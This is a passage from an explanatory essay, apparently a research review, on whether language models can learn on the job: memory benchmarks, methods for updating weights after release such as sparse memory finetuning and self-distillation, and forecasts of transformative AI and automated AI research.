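| Notepad | 7.8% | 18.2% | 9.4% |
| Mem0 | 20.2% | | |
| ACE | 8.6% | | |
| Codex or Claude Code | 14.6% | 23.9% | |

The researchers conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems, but it is safer to conclude that no memory system was clearly better than keeping everything in context, and that some were much worse. With GPT-5.4, plain context clearly beat the notepad and ACE, and ACE cost more than three times as much to run. But Mem0 matched plain context on gain at about the same cost, although its scores were lower overall, and the notepad did slightly better than plain context with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Snorkel AI page gives slightly different figures from the paper and puts Mem0 ahead of plain context on gain, by 22.4% to 18.9%. Most of these figures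 have margins of error between 3 and 9 percentage points.

The radio scans show how much the method can matter. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 out of 90 when reset before every scan. With its full history it scored 46, because it could list channels it had seen earlier that were silent in the current scan. With ACE it still scored about 20, apparently because the playbook did not preserve the list of channels, which was almost all the agent needed.

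Stored experience can also make a model perform worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds at poker with no memory, but only 115 when it kept a notepad. It did slightly better with its full history than with no memory, so its own notes must have made it play worse.

Asawa and colleagues show two failures from the agents' records that help explain why the gains are so low. In the sales forecasts, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next score, it decided it had underestimated demand and predicted growth from 321 to 580 in four years. It was reacting to the latest feedback instead of combining several years of evidence. In the survival estimates, an agent had seen the relevant variables in earlier studies, but when a new study lacked them, it dismissed them as belonging to a different study and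 submitted the same three numbers for 28 groups of patients.

The researchers also split each system's gain into two parts. The first is the gain on the first task after a change, when the system can rely only on what it learned before the change, and the second is the gain on the tasks that follow, when it has some experience of the new conditions. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on the first task after a change. It adapted to each new set of conditions but carried little from one to the next, even though all the earlier evidence was still in its context.

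Asawa suspects that memory systems do worse partly because written memories are hard to revise. A model that has turned its experience into a confident note may be less likely to revise it, whereas raw records don't commit it to a conclusion. He calls this an intuition, not an explanation. The series of tasks are also short, which favours plain context. The longest has 120 tasks, whereas an employee may do thousands, and Asawa asks whether performance with plain context would decline over hundreds.

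Later results on memory are more favourable. *FlowState* (2026) describes a system that saves the state of a task as the agent works, so the agent can return to it. The system did better than giving the model the full history with each of three models, and with one of them it used 43.2% fewer tokens. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best memory system answered 65.6% of questions about long past conversations correctly, against 66.6% with the full history. These questions test recall more than learning, but if a short memory lowers accuracy by only one percentage point, it could be worth using once the history is too long to keep.

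A benchmark with almost the same name, CL-bench, tests whether a model can apply new rules, procedures or data given in its context. It therefore measures learning from supplied material rather than improvement over a series of the system's own attempts.

### An exam that mixes ability with learning

In October 2026, *Continual Learning Exam* reported results for 17 combinations of model and harness on much more realistic work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. In one example, an engineer has to find out which bug fixes a chip needs, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes to an older design, check its security and write a notice for customers. Failing a level ends the task, and all later levels count as failed. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and completed 28 of the 120 tasks.

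A system that learned nothing from experience could get the same result, so this is not a reliable measure of how well AI learns from experience. A level has about 27 criteria on average, and a submission must meet all of them. If a system has a 99% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others and of anything it did before, it has a 0.99²⁷, or about 76%, chance of passing a level. It must pass the levels in order, so it passes all five in about 26% of tasks, compared with 23.3% for Claude Opus 5. Overall, it passes about 48% of levels.

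The example doesn't show that Opus 5 failed to learn. Later levels use files and findings from earlier ones, so the system must at least have used its previous work. But the score doesn't distinguish learning from competence. In a second run of the exam, each system received feedback after a failed submission and could try again once. This raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but a second attempt would help even a system that remembered nothing from one task to the next. The exam's developers say that isolating knowledge carried across tasks would take a matched run with the harness reset before each task, and they did not do one.

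Six models each ran in two harnesses, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, and passed an average of 28.2% of levels in the first and 16.8% in the second. The weights were the same, so the whole gap came from the surrounding software. Better memory may explain part of it, but so may better handling of files and tools.

### When earlier work is worth remembering

Experience can only help if later tasks have something in common with earlier ones. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested this with two kinds of series built from coding, research and reasoning tasks. They designed the controlled series so that later tasks could reuse solutions or evidence from earlier ones, while the other series had no such guarantee. Memory designs differed clearly in how well they picked up new knowledge in the controlled series, but hardly differed in the uncontrolled ones, where gains were often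 small and memory sometimes made the agent worse.

*ContinualSkillBench* has 100 connected subtasks in each of five fields, and agents that worked through them in order generally improved, but by very different amounts depending on the model and the field. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) uses a simple design that could help explain such differences. Agents attempt a difficult task either directly or after practising two related basic ones. Those that practise keep the experience either as a record in context or as saved skills.

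*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which tests how well systems use new information from news, changes to programming libraries and the history of a user's preferences. Systems have to replace outdated information, combine new facts with old ones, use a fact that the question refers to only indirectly, and recognise when they lack the information to answer. Both retrieval systems and systems trained on the new information showed common, systematic failures, so some problems with stored memories may persist even when the weights change.

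### Learning across research projects

The argument about transformative AI depends most on whether systems get better at AI research as they do more of it. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested five agents on series of three to five small machine-learning projects, such as forecasting electricity use or finding the formula behind noisy data. Each agent had 30 minutes per project to write code, run experiments and choose a final solution. In one run the agent kept its conversation, files and results from earlier projects, and in the other it started every project afresh.

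The researchers measured both the quality of the final solution and how early good solutions appeared. For the second measure, they tracked the best score reached so far and averaged it over the full 30 minutes. Suppose one agent reaches 80 points after 3 minutes, another reaches 80 after 12, and neither improves further. Their final scores are the same, but their averages are 72 and 48.

| Agent | Final score when reset | Change in final score with experience | Change in average best score with experience |
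|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |

All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their experience, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better ones. Agents with experience led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through, but by only 1.2 at the deadline. Most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs each, and repeated runs with GPT-5.6-Sol differed by up to 7.1 points on the speed measure, so the smaller gains in the last column could partly be chance.

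Most of the benefit came from reaching a first working solution sooner. Kimi K3 reached its first one 9.2 minutes earlier with experience than without, which alone could account for roughly all of its gain in speed. When Qin and colleagues controlled for the time and quality of the first solution, experience did not make any agent improve faster from there. The agents had learned to start faster, perhaps by reusing code, but had not become better at research in the sense of making more progress from a given starting point.

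The researchers then tried to separate useful knowledge from everything else in a continuing session by starting a new session for each project and giving the agent only cards summarising what it had learned before. The cards came from either the same series or an unrelated one. For three of the four agents with reported results, relevant cards led to better first solutions than irrelevant ones, but slowed the search overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern. In one case, very specific cards kept it working with a weaker type of model. None of the agents reliably reached better final solutions with relevant cards.

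These projects were short, and each series had only five. In a further test that allowed 15, 30 or 60 minutes per project, experience improved the final solution less as the time increased, because an agent without experience could catch up. That is reassuring for anyone using a model on isolated projects. But on the artificial datasets, the speed advantage was generally larger on later projects than on the first, so a series of hundreds might show an effect that is not visible in five.

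### Whether stronger models gain more

If general progress in AI also improves learning from experience, the problem might disappear as models get better. The best evidence for this comes from the June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had the model play Slay the Spire, a card game in which the player builds a deck over many battles, with and without files for keeping notes. The notes improved its performance three times as much as they improved that of Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model. Fable 5 also reached the game's final act three times as often.

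Comparing scores with and without notes is a good test because it shows how much memory contributes, not just how well the model plays. But the announcement gives only ratios. A threefold improvement could mean that notes raised the older model's score by 1% and the newer model's by 3%, or that they raised them by 20% and 60%. The figure for the final act doesn't separate memory from skill. One game chosen by the developer is also a narrow basis for a general claim.

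In other comparisons, stronger systems gained less from experience. On the benchmark of Asawa and colleagues, with the full history in context, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% against 25.4% for the smaller Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2% against 16.4% for the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Chance could explain the gap between the Claude models but not the one between the Gemini models. Among the research agents that Qin and colleagues tested, the two that scored best after a reset got no benefit from experience in their final solutions.

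A stronger model should be better at using experience, but it may also need less of it. The second effect could explain the research results, because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol may already have been close to the best solutions that the data allowed. It explains the results of Asawa and colleagues much less well, because no model can predict which invented column names a database uses, and all the models had plenty of room to improve. The generally stronger models also weren't always better at these tasks. Without memory, Opus 4.7 won half as much at poker as Sonnet 4.6.

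So gain has not risen reliably with general ability, at least up to the models of mid-2026. The newest models could differ, but no gain scores seem to be public for any model released since September. In late November the leaderboard on the Snorkel AI page still listed only its original 12 systems, none using a model newer than GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7, although the company's other leaderboards already included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Running those two models through the same six series, with and without resets, would be a much better test than another record score on separate tasks.

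## Changing the weights after release

Notes and long contexts have so far given models only modest gains from experience. The alternative is to change the weights after release, which bears on the third premise of the argument for a delay, that lasting learning is hard to achieve. Since 2025 several research groups have found ways to update a finished language model with much less forgetting. Most of them used small models and short series of updates, so their results are stronger evidence that the problem can be solved than that products will soon include a solution.

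Many of these experiments use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a table W of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all 16.8 million of them. LoRA leaves W alone and learns a correction made from two thin tables, B with 8 columns and A with 8 rows:

W′ = W + BA.

The two tables contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. Such a correction is called an adapter. A developer can store it separately, add it for one customer and remove it for the next.

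### Updating a few memory slots

In the two-weight example of forgetting, the second task spoiled the first because both depended on the same weight. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, reduced this overlap in a model with 1.3 billion weights. They replaced part of one middle layer with a million memory slots, each a list of trainable numbers. For every token, the layer looks up a small number of matching slots and mixes their contents into its result. Teaching the model a fact takes three steps:

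1. Run a batch of paraphrases of the fact through the model and count how often it uses each slot.
2. Score each slot i by (its share of all uses in the batch) × log[1,001 / (nᵢ + 1)], where nᵢ is the number of batches, out of 1,000 from ordinary pretraining text, that also use the slot.
3. Take a gradient step on the 500 slots with the highest scores and leave everything else unchanged.

A slot that all 1,000 ordinary batches use scores zero, because log(1,001/1,001) = 0. Such a slot may help with grammar, so changing it would be risky. If only nine of the batches use a slot, the logarithm is log(1,001/10), or about 4.6, and the slot is more likely to hold something specific to the fact.

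The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and then tested it on a separate set of general questions. Its score on those questions dropped by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and 71% after LoRA, but only 11% after the sparse updates. The sparse updates also taught it the new facts at least as well as the other two methods did. The sparse method had to be selective about which slots it updated, because updating every slot that a batch used still caused severe forgetting. Part of its advantage came from using a simpler form of gradient descent, but it also forgot less when all three methods used the same form.

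Sutton and Javed propose that each new example should change only a few weights. Javed expects that developers would have to train a new model from scratch to benefit from such algorithms. That may be too pessimistic for learning facts. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes adding memory layers to pretrained models. The modified models learned quickly with little forgetting, while ordinary fine-tuning taught the models little and badly damaged their mathematical reasoning.

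The method is also least needed for facts, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, because a harness can look them up. They would like coding agents to improve with practice, where it is much less clear what a harness should look up, but they have not yet tested the method on such tasks.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less than imitation

Developers often teach a finished model a new skill by training it to imitate worked answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared this with reinforcement learning, in which the only feedback was whether an attempt had succeeded. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry or using software tools, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare those that had learned the new task equally well. Scores on unrelated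 benchmarks fell substantially after imitation, most of all when the new task was mathematics, but hardly changed after reinforcement learning.

The proposed reason is that most tasks have many correct answers. Reinforcement learning works on the model's own attempts, so it mainly strengthens correct answers that the model already gives fairly often. Imitation pulls the model towards whichever answer the demonstrator happened to write. The researchers measure how far the trained model p has moved from the original p₀ by the KL divergence, Σ p₀(y) log[p₀(y)/p(y)], where the sum runs over possible answers y. Here is an invented case with two correct answers and one wrong one:

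| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| After imitating someone who prefers B | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 1.42 |

Both trained models are right 90% of the time, but the imitator had to change much more to reach that accuracy because it had to unlearn A, even though A was never wrong.

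This distance, measured on the new task alone, predicted how much a model forgot about other tasks. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, the researchers also trained a model to imitate correct answers chosen to be as close as possible to what the original model would have given. This model forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. Staying close to the original model therefore seems to be what protects old skills, and reinforcement learning is only one way to stay close. The researchers do not yet fully understand why the distance matters.

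This is encouraging for companies, because they already use a lot of reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and much of what an employee learns on the job comes without a score.

### Training a model on its own better-informed answers

A model often does a task better with a good example in its context, and self-distillation uses this to train the weights without a score. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model as both student and teacher:

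1. Give the student a question, and let it write an answer.
2. Give the teacher the same question together with an expert's answer.
3. For each token the student wrote, compare the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to every possible token at that point.
4. Adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The student isn't given the expert's answer, so it has to learn to solve problems without it. Because it trains on its own attempts, it also stays fairly close to the original model. On a test of using software tools, a model with 7 billion weights solved 42% of problems without help and 100% with a demonstration in context. Its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 with the demonstration, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by imitation.

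The researchers then taught one model to use tools, answer chemistry questions and answer medical questions, in that order. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with imitation, each skill declined as soon as training moved to the next one.

They also tested new facts, taken from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025 that the model could not have seen. The last column of the table covers questions that depend on the new facts without asking for them directly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

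| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Imitation of answers about the articles | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Fixed weights, with the right article in context | 91% | 100% |

The method depends on in-context learning, so it should improve as models do. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than imitation when the model had 3 billion weights, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. If that trend continues, results from small models will understate how well the method works in frontier models.

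Lampinen complained that there was no general method for carrying what a model learns in context into later work. Self-distillation is a plausible candidate, but it needs good demonstrations and some forgetting remains. It also struggles to change a model's whole way of working, such as getting a model to reason in writing when it didn't before. Shenfeld and colleagues leave for future work the problem of learning from noisy examples or ordinary conversations, which make up most experience in a job.

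### Models that write their own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) uses the two loops of meta-learning to train a model to write its own fine-tuning data, much as people often learn from a text by rewriting it as notes. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes a list of its implications, and is fine-tuned on that list. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, the researchers compare several lists for each passage and train the model to write more lists like the one that led to the best answers.

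Without the passage, a model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on the passage raised this only to 33.5%. Adding implications the model wrote raised it to 39.7%, and to 47.0% after two rounds of the outer loop. Implications written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave a slightly lower score of 46.3%. So part of the difficulty of teaching a model new facts lies in how the training text presents them, and a model can learn to present them better.

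In a second experiment, a model with a billion weights chose its own training settings for ARC puzzles. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before the outer loop. However, the researchers tested it on only eight puzzles, all picked because they knew the model could solve them with the right settings.

When the researchers applied one update after another, the model got gradually worse on earlier passages. Each trial update also took 30 to 45 seconds, because the outer loop has to fine-tune and test a whole model to find out whether a list was any good. This testing requires a set of questions too. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that the model learns to choose only its training data and settings, while people decide in advance how the weights change.

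### Changing weights during reading

Byrnes's argument about imitation applies to models whose weights stay fixed while they run. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) built a model that keeps training as it reads. It predicts the next 1,000 tokens of a text, compares its predictions with the real tokens, takes a gradient step, and moves on to the next 1,000. Only some of the weights in the last quarter of the layers change. An outer loop, much like MAML's, trains the starting weights so that these steps help as much as possible.

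With 3 billion weights and texts of 128,000 tokens, the model predicted text slightly better than an ordinary transformer and processed it 2.7 times as fast. Its predictions were better even before its first gradient step, so learning does not explain all of that advantage. The model also kept up with the transformer as texts got longer, whereas similar designs without this training fell behind, which is better evidence that learning helped.

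The model that updates its weights as it reads was very bad at remembering details. In a test of finding a code hidden in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text, the ordinary transformer succeeded 99% of the time and this model 6%. Its attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens, or 6.25% of the text, so it apparently found the code only when the code was in that part. The gradient steps had stored what helped to predict the text and discarded the rest. That might be enough for picking up an author's style, but not for bookkeeping, which requires exact figures. The model also starts from the same weights for every new text, so it doesn't keep what it learned from earlier ones.

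In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) at Sakana AI trained a second network that takes in a document and, in less than a second, outputs an adapter for the language model. This requires no gradient steps after release. They trained the network to produce adapters that let the model answer as if the document were in its context. With an adapter in place of the passage, a language model with 2 billion weights reached 82.5% of its performance with the passage in context. On a sample of the same questions, ordinary gradient training took more than ten minutes per passage and did worse.

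In October 2026, *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues) extended the idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. On unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly with adapters and 63.4% without. This shows that the adapters store much of a document's text, but not that the model can use it well. Each document also has a separate adapter, and the second network does not get better as it processes more documents, so the adapters are closer to a compact set of notes than to growing expertise.

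### Parts that change at different speeds

A transformer has parts that change with every token and weights that never change after training. In *Nested Learning*, a paper from Google, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) present Hope, a design with several blocks of weights that update at different rates between these extremes. For example, one block might change every thousand tokens, another every hundred thousand and a third every ten million. The fast block adapts and forgets quickly. The slower blocks keep information that stays useful for longer, and the model can partly recover what a fast block has lost.

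This is close to the more basic change that Lampinen thought might be needed. Behrouz and colleagues report promising results on learning new languages, adding new categories and answering questions about new texts. They present Hope as a proof of concept. It matters to the argument mainly because it gives researchers a concrete design to scale up if adding learning methods to ordinary transformers is not enough.

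### When changing the weights is better than changing the context

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight methods on a model with 8 billion weights. Some rewrote the model's instructions or a playbook of advice, some changed its weights, and some compressed text into a small add-on. The best method depended on how the world changed.

When the model learned three unrelated tasks in a row, rewriting the instructions improved its answers to finance questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared once it moved on to biology. Only a form of self-distillation left the model at least as good as before on all three tasks. The useful signal for predicting from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise was weak and spread over many reports. Rewritten instructions and reinforcement learning did worse on future years, while self-distillation improved.

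The results were different when facts on Wikipedia changed from month to month. Rewriting the instructions taught the model the most new facts, though the model lost some that hadn't changed. Self-distillation was worse, and roughly halved the model's score on unchanged facts. Reinforcement learning was the best of the weight-changing methods. In a series of connected tasks in an email program, a playbook raised one model's success on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised a smaller model's success from zero to 40.0%, but that model was learning from a stronger agent's successes rather than its own.

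The study's self-distillation method took its teacher from the previous stage of training and did not show the teacher an expert's answer, so its failure on changed facts does not contradict the good results of Shenfeld and colleagues. The study also did not test keeping all the earlier material in a longer context, an approach that matched or beat most memory systems in the tests of Asawa and colleagues. The study therefore shows that changing the weights can be better than rewriting a prompt, but not that changing them is better than using a long context.

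Researchers have made something like that comparison, with mixed results. The model answered 91% of the disaster questions correctly with the right article in its context, against 89% after self-distillation, and the Sakana adapters also did worse than putting the original passage in the context. But Devine and colleagues cite two systems whose adapters did at least as well as the context. LatentSkill, which turns written instructions for agents into adapters, did better than putting the same instructions in the context, and StreamAdapter matched or beat in-context learning with far fewer examples. Both used models of at most 14 billion weights. Changing the weights makes most sense when the experience does not fit in the context window, when the lesson is a weak pattern across thousands of cases, or when rereading the same material takes too much computation.

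A rough calculation shows how many questions it takes for training to become cheaper than reading. The disaster articles came to about 200,000 tokens. At Kimi K3's prices, a model can read them once for $0.60 and then use the stored results for $0.06 per question. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it, the training set was about five times as long as the articles, and self-distillation takes 2.5 times as much computation as imitation. One pass of training therefore costs about 3 × 5 × 2.5 × $0.60 = $22.50, which pays for itself after 375 questions. Several passes might need one or two thousand questions. A busy customer-service team would ask that many in days, but an individual asking about an old project might never do so.

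### Retraining on everyone's experience

A company could avoid most of the technical problems by collecting experience from all its users and releasing an updated model every month. This requires no new invention, since developers already train models in stages.

Monthly updates would also total only 60 in five years, far fewer than the thousands of tasks after which Dohare and colleagues saw networks lose their ability to learn. If a model deteriorated, its developer could go back to the pretrained version and repeat the later stages with all the data collected since. For Olmo 3, everything after pretraining and its two follow-up rounds took about nine days of the main run. Repeating those stages would be much more expensive for a frontier model, but the option means that a company does not have to solve forgetting completely.

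Pooled retraining could replace much of the learning done on the job. The imaginary coding assistant whose knowledge stopped in January would learn about the software libraries released in March. If thousands of accountants corrected the same mistake, the next version could stop making it. Pooling might even help with work that differs between companies, because each workplace can serve as a separate task for meta-learning. A model trained on experience from thousands of workplaces might get better at using its context to pick up the habits of an unfamiliar one, though nobody seems to have tested this at scale.

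Training on pooled user data cannot give each user a different model. Tandon and colleagues point out that even a chatbot retrained every hour would be the same for everyone at any given moment. If one client of a video editor wants fast cuts and another wants long takes, training on both teaches the model only that tastes differ. It still needs notes or examples to match a particular client's taste. Pooled training also can't use material that clients keep private, and a lesson learned on Monday doesn't help on Tuesday. It therefore leaves out the unwritten, local knowledge on which Patel's argument is strongest.

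### Obstacles to individual copies that keep learning

None of these experiments points to an obstacle of principle, but three scientific problems remain open.

The most important problem is deciding what to learn. In nearly all the experiments, somebody supplied true facts, expert answers, scores or test questions. A working agent gets a mixture of successes, mistakes, bad advice and no feedback at all. If it trains on its own wrong conclusions, they may be harder to correct than errors in written notes. Researchers also have to show that their methods still work after thousands of updates, not just after learning three skills or a thousand facts, and that what a model stores improves its judgement.

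Other obstacles are practical. A provider can process requests from many customers together because they all use the same weights. If every customer had a full copy of a model such as Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, each copy would take up 2.8 terabytes even at one byte per weight, and the provider would lose most of the benefit of sharing. Adapters largely solve this, but they can hold less new knowledge. They also help with privacy, because a company can delete its own adapter, while removing one customer's emails from shared weights is very hard.

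Quality control may be harder. A developer can test a new release for weeks, but 10,000 customers, each with a model that updates daily, would produce 3.65 million versions a year. Any version could have learned bad behaviour, either by accident or because a user taught it deliberately. Automatic tests would catch many failures, and the developer could then restore the previous day's version. The tests would be worse at catching slow changes in judgement, which are also what make learning on the job valuable.

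These practical problems could delay a product even if the science went well. But solving them takes money and engineering, and AI companies have plenty of both. A company using one learning system for its own research would also face far fewer of these problems than one serving millions of customers.

### What the methods have achieved, and at what scale

The table covers four of the five abilities that people expect from continual learning. The fifth is forming new concepts, and there is no clear evidence that any of the methods can do this.

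| Method | Recalling new facts | Keeping old skills | Staying able to learn | Improving with practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory updates | Yes | Mostly | Over 1,000 facts | Not tested |
| Reinforcement learning | Some, when facts change | Mostly | Not tested over long series | Yes, with scores |
| Self-distillation | Yes | Mostly | Over three skills | Yes, with expert examples |
| Self-written training data | Yes | Declines with repeated updates | Not tested over long series | Yes, at writing the data |
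| Training while reading | Few exact details | Some weights stay fixed | Starts afresh with each text | Within one text |
| Adapters made from documents | Yes | Yes, by removing the adapter | Starts afresh with each document | No |
| Parts at different speeds | Promising | Promising | Not established | Not established |

The largest model in these experiments, DeepSeek v4 Flash, has about a tenth as many weights as Kimi K3, and its test measured only document storage. No published method has been shown to let a frontier-scale model keep learning through a long series of updates, turn months of its own experience into better judgement, or form new concepts in its weights.

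In October 2025, Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, described language models as typically static after deployment. Two months later, Behrouz and colleagues at Google called them "largely static" and compared them to patients who can no longer form long-term memories. Since then, no frontier laboratory appears to have announced a released model that updates its weights as people use it. One could be testing such a model internally, but Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning during 2026, and less than a month remains for one to appear publicly.

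The third premise is therefore weaker than it was when Patel wrote his essay in June 2025, at least for facts and narrow skills. Several quite different methods now work on small models, and self-distillation worked better on larger models. For judgement that builds up over months, the premise still stands, mainly because nobody has run a convincing test.

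## How unsolved continual learning would change the date of transformative AI

If nobody yet knows how to build a model whose judgement improves over months of work, the length of the delay to transformative AI depends on whether transformative AI needs such a model, how soon somebody works out how to build one, and how fast AI research goes in the meantime. Forecasters disagree on all three points, and they also forecast different events. Some give dates for a system that learns on the job, some for automated AI research, and some for superintelligence, meaning AI that does almost everything better than people.

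### Forecasts of a long wait

In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to language models, but noted that OpenAI had released its first GPT model only seven years earlier. He also pointed out that simple ideas take a long time to work in practice. Training a model on mathematics and code that a program can check seems obvious in retrospect, but by his count OpenAI's first reasoning model came two years after GPT-4.

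Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that agents able to do everything a human colleague can were about a decade away. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026), he named continual learning as one of several obstacles, along with using computers and handling images and sound. He based the estimate on how long hard but solvable problems in AI had taken before. In January 2026 Transformer quoted him as saying that continual learning was "three or four or five" big papers away. The two estimates are compatible, since five such papers could take two years or ten.

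Both forecasts assume that research continues at roughly the speed of human researchers. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, objected to this assumption in a reply to Patel. He gave even odds that AI would be able to learn on the job by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up research enough to bring an innovation that seemed to belong in 2032 forward to 2028. His reply assumes that AI can automate research before it can learn on the job.

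### Forecasts of a quick solution

Amodei and Douglas, both at Anthropic, agreed that continual learning mattered but expected it to be solved soon. Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked, which left outsiders wondering what Anthropic knew. Ryan Greenblatt gave a more specific reason for optimism in his reply to Patel, though his median for dramatic change was also around 2032. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning can also do. AI systems judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each experience, but they are improving at both.

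Douglas's forecast that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 has probably failed. With less than four weeks of the year left, no company has announced a general solution, and on 24 November Patel still said that models lacked basic learning abilities. The forecast's wording is loose enough that someone satisfied with long context windows, saved notes and frequent retraining could call it a partial success.

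Some AI models are already updated more often than once a month. The researcher Charlie O'Neill described one example in a September interview with Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to a Chinese account of the discussion, 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远* ("How far are we from RSI?"), he said that the software company Cursor tests a new version of its coding model, Composer, internally every five hours and releases it if it has improved. This is close to a product that keeps learning, although it doesn't give each customer a separate model.

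O'Neill also said that models start to lose general abilities after several hundred small updates for a single company or task, whether they learn by imitation or from a teacher model's corrections to their own attempts. Reinforcement learning avoids most of this loss, but it changes the weights so little that it adds little new knowledge. This is a good objection to the view that the successful experiments on small models only need to run for longer.

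### Automating AI research first

By November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030 and thought it could plausibly arrive in 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least the better part of a decade away. He changed his forecast because he had come to believe that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and that automated research would then compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year. He had not concluded that models could already learn on the job. On this view, AI would solve continual learning along the way.

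Patel's main reason is that AI companies need methods that measurably work, even if nobody understands them. Many useful methods combine known ideas, and current models are very good at combining known ideas in mathematics. Douglas told him that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Patel adds that a system's ability to learn can be measured, for example by how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen. An automated researcher could try thousands of learning methods and keep the ones that raise the score.

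METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

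*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra works out how much AI must be helping individual researchers to double the overall pace. A model's capability depends on both the computation used in training and the efficiency of the methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress, and growth in computation stays the same, efficiency has to improve three times as fast to double the total (½ + 3 × ½ = 2). Suppose also that the rate of discovery is proportional to

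√(research labour × computation for experiments).

Tripling this rate with the same computation takes nine times as much labour. Later discoveries are also harder to make, so Cotra estimates a factor of about ten, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. A tenfold increase in effective labour would be remarkable for models that don't learn on the job.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and recently joined OpenAI's board, expects this to happen very quickly. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within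 a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He also argued that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still leave people with very little chance of competing with it. If so, the most consequential AI would not need months of experience in ordinary jobs.

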